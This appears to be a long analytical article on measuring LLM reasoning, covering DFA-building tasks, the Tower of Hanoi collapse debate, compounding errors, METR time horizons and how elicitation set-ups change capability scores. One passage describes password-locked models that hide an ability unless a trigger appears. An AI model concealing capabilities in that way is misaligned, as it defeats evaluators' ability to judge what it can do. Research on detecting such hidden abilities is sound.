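The expression describes the strings that end in a and contain a b, except those made up of one or more b's followed by a single a. The model's DFA accepted the exceptions too. Five states are enough to recognise this language, so the difficulty is in understanding the expression, not in the size of the machine. Three of the paper's six illustrations use b(a+b)*ab, which also needs only five states.

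Not all of the published answers fit the printed prompts. The derivative answer discussed in the previous section lists its intermediate expressions, which the prompt forbids. It also places the DFA one level deeper in the JSON than the checker requires, so the checker would have rejected it before testing any strings. At least some of the error examples may therefore come from other prompts. The examples still show what kinds of mistakes the models made, but not necessarily how often the models made them under the main table's conditions.

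### New problems that are also harder

The drop from familiar to new problems is far too large to be due to chance. Under the direct prompt, it is 64 points for GPT-5.1, 56 for Gemini and 30 for Grok. Even if Grok's familiar score came from only 19 problems, its drop would be almost four standard errors. Both sets also used the same kind of prompt, so the doubts about "CoT" and "ToT" don't apply.

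Shelat and colleagues take the gap as evidence that success on such tasks "primarily reflects memorization". But their new problems are harder as well as less familiar. In their main example, all three models built a correct DFA for the language "the third letter from the end is a". All three failed on the new version, which requires the fourth letter from the end to be an a and also forbids bb anywhere before an a.

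The authors write that the two problems differ only in how they combine conditions. In fact, the familiar language needs 8 states and the new one needs 17. Running the published DFAs shows three different errors:

| Model | States in its DFA | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33 | Rejects aaaa, which is valid |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 29 | Accepts aabba, where bb comes before an a |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | Accepts aaa, which has no fourth letter from the end |

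Gemini's DFA has one state too few, so no arrangement of its transitions could make it correct. The other two DFAs have more states than necessary, so their errors are in their transitions or accepting states.

The correct answers to the familiar version also don't show whether the models memorised them. GPT-5.1 and Grok gave identical tables, which could come from a common source or from the numbering rule in the previous section. Gemini numbered its states in the order the subset construction finds them, as if it had worked them out.

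A better test would match familiar and new problems by number of states and description length. The data for a rough version already exist, because 41 of the new problems are easy and the generated ones among them need at most five states. High accuracy on the easy problems would suggest that difficulty causes most of the gap, and low accuracy would support the memorisation explanation. Shelat and colleagues don't report direct accuracy by difficulty.

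### Other tests of formal languages

No published study seems to have replicated this experiment, either with the original models or with the much stronger ones of late 2026. Other recent work tests related abilities with different set-ups.

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond regular languages. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. Regular languages need only a fixed number of states. Context-free languages, such as some a's followed by the same number of b's, need a stack. Context-sensitive languages need a tape whose length is proportional to the input's length, and recursively enumerable languages need an unlimited tape.

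ChomskyBench, a benchmark by Dong and colleagues, has 115 tasks, 24 of them on regular languages. The model has to decide whether a string belongs to a language or produce one that does, and show the steps of the corresponding machine. Deterministic programs check the results. Accuracy was lower for languages higher in the Chomsky hierarchy, but extra computation at run time steadily improved it, with no hard ceiling. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models are so inefficient at these tasks that reliable performance would take a prohibitive amount of computation, but that they are not fundamentally incapable of them.

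This diagnosis differs from the "structural weaknesses" that Shelat and colleagues infer from failures under every prompt. The tasks also differ, since models in ChomskyBench mostly follow a machine or produce a string rather than build a machine. Still, its results are a reason to be cautious about judging models' ability from runs limited to 4,000 tokens.

Kneisel, Schmellenkamp and colleagues (2026), in *NILE*, do test construction. University students had described 11 formal languages in their own words, and GPT-OSS-120B translated the descriptions into formal notation. For regular languages it wrote regular expressions, and for context-free ones it wrote grammars. It also translated each description into NILE, a notation designed to stay close to ordinary wording. For instance, "exactly three a's" is HAS(=3, a) in NILE, while a regular expression for strings of a's and b's has to spell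 out b\*ab\*ab\*ab\*. The share of correct translations was:

| Descriptions | Regular expression or grammar | NILE |
|---|---|---|
| Regular languages, used to design the prompts | 95.78% | 97.47% |
| Regular languages, held out | 82.74% | 96.75% |
| Context-free languages, used to design the prompts | 72.70% | 97.99% |
| Context-free languages, held out | 54.04% | 70.96% |

On the held-out regular languages, changing the notation raised accuracy by 14 points with the same model and descriptions. Part of this gain may be due to the prompts, because the NILE prompt contained 62 examples and the others at most ten. But the result suggests that a model can understand a language and still produce the wrong formal object. A DFA in JSON is further from ordinary wording than a regular expression is, so in some of the automaton experiment's failures, the model may have understood the language but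 translated it incorrectly.

In *L\*LM* (2024), an algorithm builds the DFA, and the language model only answers its questions with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The algorithm keeps track of the states, so it always returns a valid DFA that agrees with the examples it was given. A wrong answer from the language model can still lead to a wrong DFA. Allowing "unsure" and allowing more questions each improved the results.

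## Tower of Hanoi: long answers and the dispute over collapse

Tower of Hanoi can be solved with a short rule, but the list of moves roughly doubles in length with each added disk. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely from about eight disks on. Critics replied that the models had run out of space for their output, that some of the other puzzles in the study were impossible, and that a short program would have solved Hanoi. Later experiments suggest that the models mostly had the right procedure but made mistakes carrying it out.

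### A short rule for a long answer

The puzzle begins with N disks on one peg, the largest at the bottom, and ends with the same stack on another peg. Before the largest disk can move, the other N − 1 disks have to be on the spare peg, and afterwards they have to come back on top of it. Moving those N − 1 disks is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so a program can call itself:

```
def hanoi(n, source, target, spare):
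    if n == 0:
        return
    hanoi(n - 1, source, spare, target)
    print("disk", n, "from", source, "to", target)
    hanoi(n - 1, spare, target, source)
```

The minimum number of moves for N disks satisfies M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1, so M(N) = 2ᴺ − 1. Eight disks take at least 255 moves, and ten take at least 1,023.

Someone following this program by hand has to remember which nested calls are unfinished. A simpler rule needs only the current position and the previous move. Every odd-numbered move takes the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cycle, and every even-numbered move is the only legal one that doesn't move the smallest disk. With pegs 0, 1 and 2 and peg 2 as the goal, the cycle is 0, 1, 2 if N is even and 0, 2, 1 if N is odd.

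### Four puzzles and a fall to zero

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used Hanoi and three other puzzles whose size they could set. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers swap sides on a line with one free cell, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks. A simulator ran every list of moves and accepted any legal solution, even if it wasn't the shortest.

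The study mainly compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens and made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, which happened at about eight disks in Hanoi.

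On easy puzzles, Claude often found the solution early in its reasoning trace and then went on to explore wrong ones. The reasoning models wrote more as puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size where their accuracy reached zero. Most were still far below the token limit. The drop in length was largest for OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues see this drop as a sign of a fundamental limit on how well reasoning scales.

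They also put an algorithm in the prompt, so that the models would only have to carry it out. Accuracy on Hanoi and Checker Jumping hardly changed. This result is less damning than it sounds, because neither algorithm was much help. The Hanoi algorithm is the recursion above, which the models probably knew already. The Checker Jumping algorithm tries the possible moves in turn and backtracks from dead ends. A model that follows it still has to search for the solution, so the Checker Jumping test doesn't measure whether models can carry out known steps.

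### What compounding errors predict

If each move is right with the same probability, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect list is:

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 98.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 1.7% | 66% |

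If the error rate per move is constant, each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, because it roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that succeeds 90% of the time would fall to 81%, 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% over the next five disks. A graph of accuracy against the number of disks would therefore show a sudden drop even though the error rate stayed the same.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps a model can complete at a given success rate. A model with accuracy p per step completes about ln(s) / ln(p) steps with probability s. For s = 50%, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so an improvement of 0.9 percentage points makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

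Shojaee and colleagues point out that with ten disks, the first error usually comes early, around move 100 of 1,023. This is what compounding predicts, since a model with a 1% error rate per move makes its first mistake at move 100 on average, however long the list is.

But a constant error rate doesn't fit all of their results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was almost perfect on five disks. If it solved 95% of those puzzles, at a constant rate it would have solved about 66% with eight disks, but it solved almost none. With twelve disks, it also sometimes made its first error before move 50, earlier than with ten. The position of the first error varies a lot by chance, but together these results suggest that individual moves became less reliable in larger puzzles.

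Some critics blamed the collapse on sampling, since a model that draws every token at random will eventually draw a bad one. Shojaee and colleagues therefore ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which amounts to greedy decoding. It failed at eight disks, whereas with sampling it had solved 18.2% of attempts at eight and failed completely only at nine. This means random draws are not the main cause, but compounding errors still could be, because the most probable token can also be wrong. The test is also very small, because Hanoi has only one starting position for each number of disks. Repeated attempts at temperature zero should be nearly identical, so each size amounts to one attempt.

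### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025) published the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, within days and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its objections is that the full list of moves may exceed the models' token limit. At ten tokens per move, a list for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 disks takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. But a list for eight disks takes only about 2,600, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. He suggests that models end their answers early without being cut off. In one replication, a model stopped "to avoid making this too long".

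In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks and answered that with eight disks the first error comes around move 40 or 50 of 255. This is a good answer because abbreviating a list makes it end too soon, which doesn't explain an illegal move among those the model did write. Some of the other failures probably were abbreviated answers.

The objection about River Crossing is stronger. Shojaee and colleagues had used a three-person boat with six or more pairs, and those puzzles have no solution. In the revised paper, they keep only sizes below six pairs and note that most models already fail at three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. The six people and the boat can each be on either bank, so that puzzle has at most 2⁷ = 128 arrangements. Neither impossible puzzles nor long answers explain the failures at that size.

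It doesn't hold for all reasoning models of 2025, though. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable crossings, with ten attempts at each size. The model had little trouble with a two-person boat, which can carry at most three pairs across, and it reliably solved 100 pairs with a four-person boat. It did worst on four and especially five pairs with a three-person boat, where it also used the most tokens.

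The 100-pair puzzle is easy because one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time. Each actor always stays with their own agent, and the solution takes 197 crossings. Answer length alone is a poor measure of difficulty, since Gemini could write a correct list of about 200 moves when every round repeated the last but struggled with much shorter lists that require a search.

### Eight disks, a few moves at a time

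Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested the output-limit explanation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce only a few Hanoi moves per call, starting each call from the position the previous one had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks on. Tokens per call also dropped on the largest puzzles, although each call needed only a few moves. Avoiding a long answer therefore does not fully explain the shrinking traces that Shojaee and colleagues saw.

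Two copies of Gemini did worse when they took turns. They began to have difficulty at four disks, and in most attempts they made legal moves back and forth without finishing.

Short calls also have a drawback, because a model that sees only a position from the middle of the solution has to work out the next move from scratch. The simple rule about the smallest disk would give the next move, but only if the model also knows the previous one. The experiment rules out a lack of space as the explanation but leaves open whether the model could follow a rule it was given.

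*BeyondBench*, by Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), uses the position of errors to investigate why models fail. They ran 101 models on randomly generated puzzles, leaving out any whose answers wouldn't fit in a model's output. Most open models solved Hanoi with three to five disks and failed completely at six or more. In puzzles of 127 moves, ordinary models made their first error at move 23 and reasoning models at move 89. The reasoning models also tried to correct their errors but usually introduced new ones.

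Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to poor state management, meaning that the model loses track of where the disks are. That is plausible, but where the first error occurs doesn't prove it, because a model that tracked every disk correctly and occasionally misapplied the rule would also fail somewhere in the middle. Comparing the disk positions written in the trace with the real ones would distinguish the two explanations.

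### A program in place of the moves

Lawsen also asked several models for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Writing out all 32,767 moves would take about 330,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact scores and acknowledges that there were too few trials for firm statistics.

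The result is less impressive than the number 15 makes it sound, because the number of disks is only an argument in the code above, and a program for 15 disks is the same as one for three. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are standard and probably in the training data, and say they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. Both sides are right about what their own test measures. A correct program shows that the model can produce the general solution, so its failures on the move list probably don't come from not knowing the solution. It doesn't show that the model could make 32,767 moves, or that it could find the solution to a puzzle that isn't in textbooks.

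For someone who needs the answer, the program is clearly better, much as a solver was for arithmetic with large numbers. *BeyondBench* reports that without tools, accuracy across all of its tasks fell by about 17% for GPT-5 and 44% for the small GPT-5-nano. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two frontier models collapsed on deep circuit problems when they reasoned unaided, but their accuracy per step stayed much steadier when they could write and run code. All of the deep requests without tools had completed, so failed requests don't explain the difference.

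### Models that repeat their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues think that Shojaee and colleagues mistook failures of execution for failures of reasoning, since the models follow the correct plan for many moves before going wrong. To study execution alone, they designed a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns common words numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, it gets one word and has to look up that word's number and add it to a running total.

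All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B with thinking off, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the conversation went on, whereas it would have stayed level with a constant error rate.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect, so the length of the conversation hardly affected them. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, and larger models were just as susceptible. Models are trained to continue text in a likely way, and text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. Feng and colleagues saw something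 similar when a failed branch stayed in a trace.

With thinking on, the Qwen3 models no longer showed the effect and were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. They worked out each turn from scratch, without referring to earlier answers in their traces. For models without thinking, removing the history helped, but telling them to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem.

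The last experiment put many additions into a single turn and looked for the largest number that a model gets right at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Additions in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, direct answering | at most 6 |

If the errors are independent, GPT-5 makes about one error per 10,000 additions. At that rate, it could add correctly for far more steps than the 255 moves of eight-disk Hanoi. But the tasks aren't equivalent, because numbers can be added in any order and in groups, while each Hanoi move depends on the position produced by all the earlier moves.

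### A million moves without an error

If errors in the context cause further errors, giving the model a fresh context for every move should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, to solve Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

The program asks the model for one move per call. The prompt contains a strategy that works for any even number of disks, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the program passes to the next call. For each move, the program collects answers until one has three more votes than any other. It discards any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.

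Voting is remarkably effective when errors are rare. Suppose that a single answer is right with probability p and that all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right one then gets k votes ahead first with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ). With p = 99.9%, roughly the level that Meyerson and colleagues observed, this gives:

| Lead required | Chance that one move is wrong | Chance of a perfect list for 20 disks |
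|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | practically 0% |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. But the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call, because two long answers rarely match in every detail.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, because a mistake that the model makes every time would win the vote. In a trial of 10,000 moves, run twice, the model got no move wrong both times. In the full run, it did repeat errors on some moves, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Repeated errors were more common among very long or badly formatted answers, so the program discards those answers. A long trace was again a warning sign, with roughly one answer in ten wrong beyond about 700 tokens.

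Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. A larger puzzle doesn't make each move harder, at least for a model that is given the rule and the correct position. In a single long trace, the growing difficulty must come largely from keeping track of both. This helps explain why the short calls of Dellibarda Varela and colleagues failed. Those calls apparently lacked the rule and the previous move, and there was no vote to catch mistakes.

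The result is weaker evidence about the model's own abilities, because people chose the strategy and the size of the steps, and a program ran the loop and counted the votes. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code could solve the puzzle, and present it only as a test of execution. *LEAD* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Hanoi and Checker Jumping, calling decomposition a prerequisite for stable execution over many steps.

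### Puzzles and working hours in 2026

In the most relevant test of newer models, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues ran six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on Hanoi, River Crossing and seven other puzzles. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%, as the puzzles got larger. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

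They expect a model that truly reasons to get worse gradually and one that matches patterns to collapse. But their own formula for Hanoi, per-move accuracy raised to the number of moves, drops sharply even with a constant error rate. They define the collapse threshold as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, and every falling curve has such a point. If errors are independent, that point comes where the success rate is about 37%. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would therefore "collapse" at ten disks, even though its reasoning doesn't change there. The threshold is useful for comparing models, but an abrupt fall isn't evidence of pattern matching.

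There seem to be no published Hanoi scores for the leading models of late 2026. The best recent measure of how long a task models can complete uses practical work, mostly software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that take people far longer than the original ones and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

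The trend is more certain than any single horizon estimate. When Cotra (2026) wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and had to estimate how long people would need for many of them. When ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about those human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Progress also depends on the kind of task. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

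A model's time horizon is a poor guide to how many steps it can write without a mistake. At one move per second, a person who knows the rule needs about four minutes to solve the puzzle with eight disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't solve it, even though its time horizon was about 50 minutes. A software agent can run its code, read the error message and fix the mistake, so a wrong step usually only delays it, whereas the first illegal move in a list of Hanoi moves ends the attempt.

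## What a prompting score says about capability

Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never listed the 255 moves for eight disks correctly, yet it could write a program that prints all 32,767 moves for fifteen. Whether it "can solve Tower of Hanoi" therefore depends on whether writing a program counts. A model that succeeds can do the task with that prompt, budget and set of tools, but one that fails might still succeed with a different set-up. Searching for a set-up that works is called elicitation.

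### Capability relative to a set-up

A definition makes this asymmetry precise. Let a set-up s consist of the prompt, the decoding rule, the reasoning setting, the tools and the rule for combining several attempts. Let p(s) be the share of tasks of some kind that the model solves under s, and c(s) the cost per task. Relative to a class S of set-ups, a budget B and a threshold τ, the model has the capability if

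```
some s in S has  c(s) ≤ B  and  p(s) ≥ τ
```

One set-up in S that reaches the threshold within budget B proves the claim, but disproving it requires ruling out every set-up in S that fits within B. Widening S or raising B can therefore change a "no" to a "yes", but not the reverse. For example, with a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 in 2023 could solve the harder Games of 24 if S included tree search and B allowed for the much greater computation it needs, but not if S contained only direct answering and single chains of thought.

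*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by a model's chance of solving a task under a fixed computing budget. A task is within the model's capability if that chance is at least δ, a threshold that excludes lucky guesses, and practically impossible if the chance is below a tiny ε. The model occasionally solves tasks in between.

Another definition uses the average score across prompts instead of the score from the best set-up. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability if its expected score, over a distribution of questions and a distribution of prompts, is clearly above a baseline and stays there when the wording changes slightly. If a model scores 90% with one prompt and 5% with each of nine others, its best score is 90% but its average is 13.5%. The best score is useful for judging what a skilled attacker could do with the model, while the average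 is useful for predicting how well it will work for someone who just types in a question.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) is closer to the second view. It treats capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar tasks, so a single failed item is not enough to diagnose a weakness. Ambiguous wording or a faulty answer parser could also have caused the failure.

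A correct answer can also be misleading, because the prompt may give it away or the model may have seen the problem in training. A model that can really build a DFA for "the third letter from the end is a" should also succeed when x and y replace a and b, and should produce a different machine when "third" becomes "fourth".

Picking the best of many prompts also inflates a score. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 50%, and an experimenter tries each on 100 problems. If the results are independent, the best prompt will score about 59% on average by luck. The experimenter can avoid this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of problems and measuring its score on another.

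### When repeated failure counts

Repeated failure is evidence that a model can't do something, although the elicitation reading, taken to the extreme, makes this impossible to show because there is always another prompt to try. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has an ability and that, if it does, each reasonable prompt has a 25% chance of revealing it. After eight independent prompts fail, the chance that the model has the ability falls to 9%.

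This result depends mostly on the prompts being independent. If the eight prompts reword a single idea, they count as little more than one, and the chance falls only to about 43%. The prompts in the automaton experiment, for example, all forbade written working. Eight failures are much more informative if the set-ups differ in whether the model may write steps, how many tokens it gets, and what notation it must use.

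*Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) found that CoT prompts brought no overall gain on abstract puzzles for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model Alpaca-LoRA. It concludes that prompt quality matters little and that the models' reasoning is at fault. But one extra style of prompt is a small sample for such a strong conclusion. GPT-3.5 also improved on two of the datasets, and CoT often lowers accuracy on hidden-rule puzzles anyway.

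Reasoning models from 2025 failed on the Tower of Hanoi with about eight or more disks under several quite different set-ups, yet Meyerson and colleagues got a smaller model through 20 disks. The failures were good evidence about the set-ups tested, but not about every way of using a model.

*The Elicitation Game* tests elicitation methods on language models trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Every prompt without the password can fail to reveal the ability, even though the model has it.

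For a company choosing a model to use through a fixed interface, an ability nobody can reach makes no practical difference. That reasoning is less convincing as a basis for safety decisions. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have repeatedly found hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release. METR (2024) adds that someone could steal a model and fine-tune it, and that the many users of a public model will try far more prompts than any evaluator.

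### Four ways to raise a score

A higher score after a change of set-up doesn't always mean that the change revealed something the model could already do. It may instead have added computation or information, or moved part of the work to a tool:

| Source of the gain | Example | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing an ability | Naming the notation that the grader reads | Keep the budget fixed and add no facts about the answer |
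| Adding computation | More reasoning tokens or more samples | Give every method the same budget |
| Adding information | Worked examples, hints, counterexamples | Give every method the same information |
| Moving work to a tool | A program that checks or calculates | Score what the model writes without the program |

One technique can do several of these things. Asking a model to think step by step may reveal an ability, but it also makes the model do more computation, and worked examples give it more information as well.

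Davidson and colleagues instead group improvements by technique, such as prompting, tools or ways of choosing among solutions. They estimate that matching the gain from a few worked examples on the language benchmark SuperGLUE would take more than 26 times as much training computation. They give the same figure for a trained verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions on a mathematics benchmark. But the examples help by giving the model information about the task, while the verifier helps by choosing among many attempts. Davidson and colleagues estimate that running the model with the verifier takes 200 times as much computation as running the model alone.

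### Learning regular expressions from counterexamples

*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala et al., 2026) varied all four in one study. A model receives strings labelled 1 or 0 and has to find a regular expression for the hidden language. A program grades the answer exactly by comparing the expression's DFA with the target's.

Suppose the hidden language is a\*b, over the letters a, b and c. The model is given b, ab and aab as strings in the language, and a, ba and c as strings outside it. The expression (a+b+c)\*b fits all six examples but is wrong. A program called the teacher looks for strings that match only one of the two expressions, and finds bb and cb. It can also combine them into a "clustered" counterexample, [bc]b, which stands for both strings.

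Liu, Sala and colleagues compared three conditions:

- In the standard condition, the model gets randomly chosen labelled strings, from 3 up to 3,000 of them.
- In the counterexample condition, it gets clustered counterexamples to its earlier guesses, for up to 12 rounds.
- The full system also shows the model its previous expression and reasoning. In each round, a program checks the syntax and the fit to the examples, and the model gets up to three chances to repair its expression.

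They measured difficulty by the size of the smallest DFA, from three to nine states, and by star depth, which is how deeply the stars are nested. The expression a\* has depth 1 and (a\*b)\* has depth 2. Star depth turned out to be the better predictor of failure. The "extended" expressions allow further operations, such as negation. These are some of the success rates for GPT-OSS-120B:

| Expressions | Random strings | Counterexamples | Full system |
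|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, depth 1 | 50.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Simple, depth 3 | 27.0% | 61.9% | 77.8% |
| Simple, depth 4 | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Extended, depth 1 | 66.7% | 77.8% | 84.1% |
| Extended, depth 2 | 38.9% | 68.5% | 74.1% |

Each simple row covers 21 expressions, with three runs per expression. At depth 4, the full system raised the number of successful runs from 2 to 24 out of 63.

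A more detailed prompt can reveal an ability that a bare prompt hides. The checker reads an unusual notation, in which letters need spaces between them and + means "or". The model solved 3 of 21 problems at depth 1 when the prompt only asked for a regular expression and the model received counterexamples but no other aids. When the prompt also specified the syntax and answer format, it solved 15. These instructions gave no information about the hidden language. Someone who had run only the bare prompt might have concluded that the model was bad at inferring languages, when many of its answers were unusable.

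Explicitly asking GPT-OSS to reason did not help it solve more problems. It solved 15, 8 and 7 problems at depths 1, 2 and 3 without the request, and 15, 7 and 7 with it. Liu, Sala and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the model already reasons before it answers.

**Adding computation.** They also ran GPT-5.4 at two levels of reasoning effort, with the same limit on output tokens:

| Effort and condition | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
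|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, random strings | 38.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Medium, full system | 90.5% | 47.6% | 57.1% |
| Extra high, random strings | 90.5% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| Extra high, full system | 100% | 95.2% | 85.7% |

At depths 2 and 3, raising the reasoning effort improved GPT-5.4's results more than adding the full feedback system at medium effort did. Someone who tested only medium effort could easily have concluded that the model needed feedback to solve problems it can largely solve by thinking longer. Feedback still helped at the higher setting. At depth 4, GPT-5.4 with the full system and extra-high effort solved 85.7% of the problems, so the 38.1% in the first table reflects a limit of GPT-OSS-120B, not of the method.

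**Adding information.** The standard condition allowed up to 3,000 strings, so a shortage of examples can't easily explain its low scores. The counterexamples were better chosen, because each one exposed a mistake in the current guess. They helped even in the middle condition, where the model saw a growing list of labelled strings but not its earlier expressions. Clustering the counterexamples helped further. At depth 2, the full system solved 18 of 21 problems with clustered counterexamples and 10 with ordinary ones.

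The teacher can choose counterexamples so well because it has the answer. Someone trying to find an unknown rule in practice would have no such teacher. Liu, Sala and colleagues point out that test cases or known constraints could also supply counterexamples, but those would usually catch fewer mistakes. The success rates therefore measure the model together with a teacher that has the answer.

The repair loop moves the work of testing an expression against every example from the model to a tool. Removing the loop lowered the number of solved problems from 21 to 18 at depth 1, from 18 to 14 at depth 2 and from 16 to 14 at depth 3. Repair also gives the model extra attempts, but those alone don't seem to explain the benefit. When the model proposed ten expressions per round and a program kept the best, it did no better than with one proposal and no repair.

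These smaller comparisons used one run per expression, so one expression changes a score by almost five points. The benefit of showing the model its previous reasoning is especially uncertain. Without this step, the model solved one fewer problem at depth 1, two fewer at depth 2 and the same number at depth 3, but its score on the harder extended expressions rose from 77.8% to 88.9%.

### One model, several scores

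In the clearest example of revealing an ability, Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, gave Google's PaLM-2 Large plain questions and changed only the decoding. Their program tries each of the ten most probable first tokens and continues each path greedily. It then picks the path whose answer has the largest gap in probability between the best and second-best token, which serves as a measure of the model's confidence.

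One question asks for the total price of 16 glasses when each costs $5 but every second glass costs only 60% of that. The greedy path immediately answers "$60.00", with a confidence of 0.029. Another path begins with "We can calculate", works through the steps and reaches the correct answer, $64, with a confidence of 0.994. This decoding method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%.

Wang and Zhou also controlled for the extra computation that ten paths take. Self-consistency with ten ordinary samples and the same plain prompt reached only 40.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from finding paths with written steps, which the model could produce but rarely started.

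The gains shrank on longer symbolic tasks. Accuracy rose from 70% to 94% with two coin flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four, because the model lost track of the coin's state. Wang and Zhou conclude that on such tasks, few-shot CoT examples teach the model a procedure more than they reveal one it already has. A high few-shot score on a synthetic puzzle may therefore reflect the examples as much as the model's ability.

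A prompt that brings out an ability in one model can be redundant in a later one. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 198 hard science questions, running each question 25 times with each prompt. Compared with a request to answer directly, "Think step by step" raised the average score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model without built-in reasoning, by 11.7%. Among the reasoning models, it changed the average score by +2.9% for o3-mini, +3.1% for o4-mini and −3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and responses took 20–80% longer. OpenAI likewise advises that such prompts are unnecessary for its o-series models.

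The reasoning models can reason under both prompts, so their figures measure only the effect of the extra instruction. The questions were also multiple choice, so the result may not carry over to symbolic construction tasks.

Meincke and colleagues asked each question 25 times, so they could also count only the questions that a model got right every time. By that standard, CoT lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by 17.2%, although it generally raised average scores for models without built-in reasoning. Rare errors lower this strict score more than they lower an average, much as they do when an answer is a long list of moves that must all be correct.

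Formatting alone can matter even more. Apollo Research cites a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues in which subtle formatting changes to few-shot prompts moved some open models' scores by up to 76 points.

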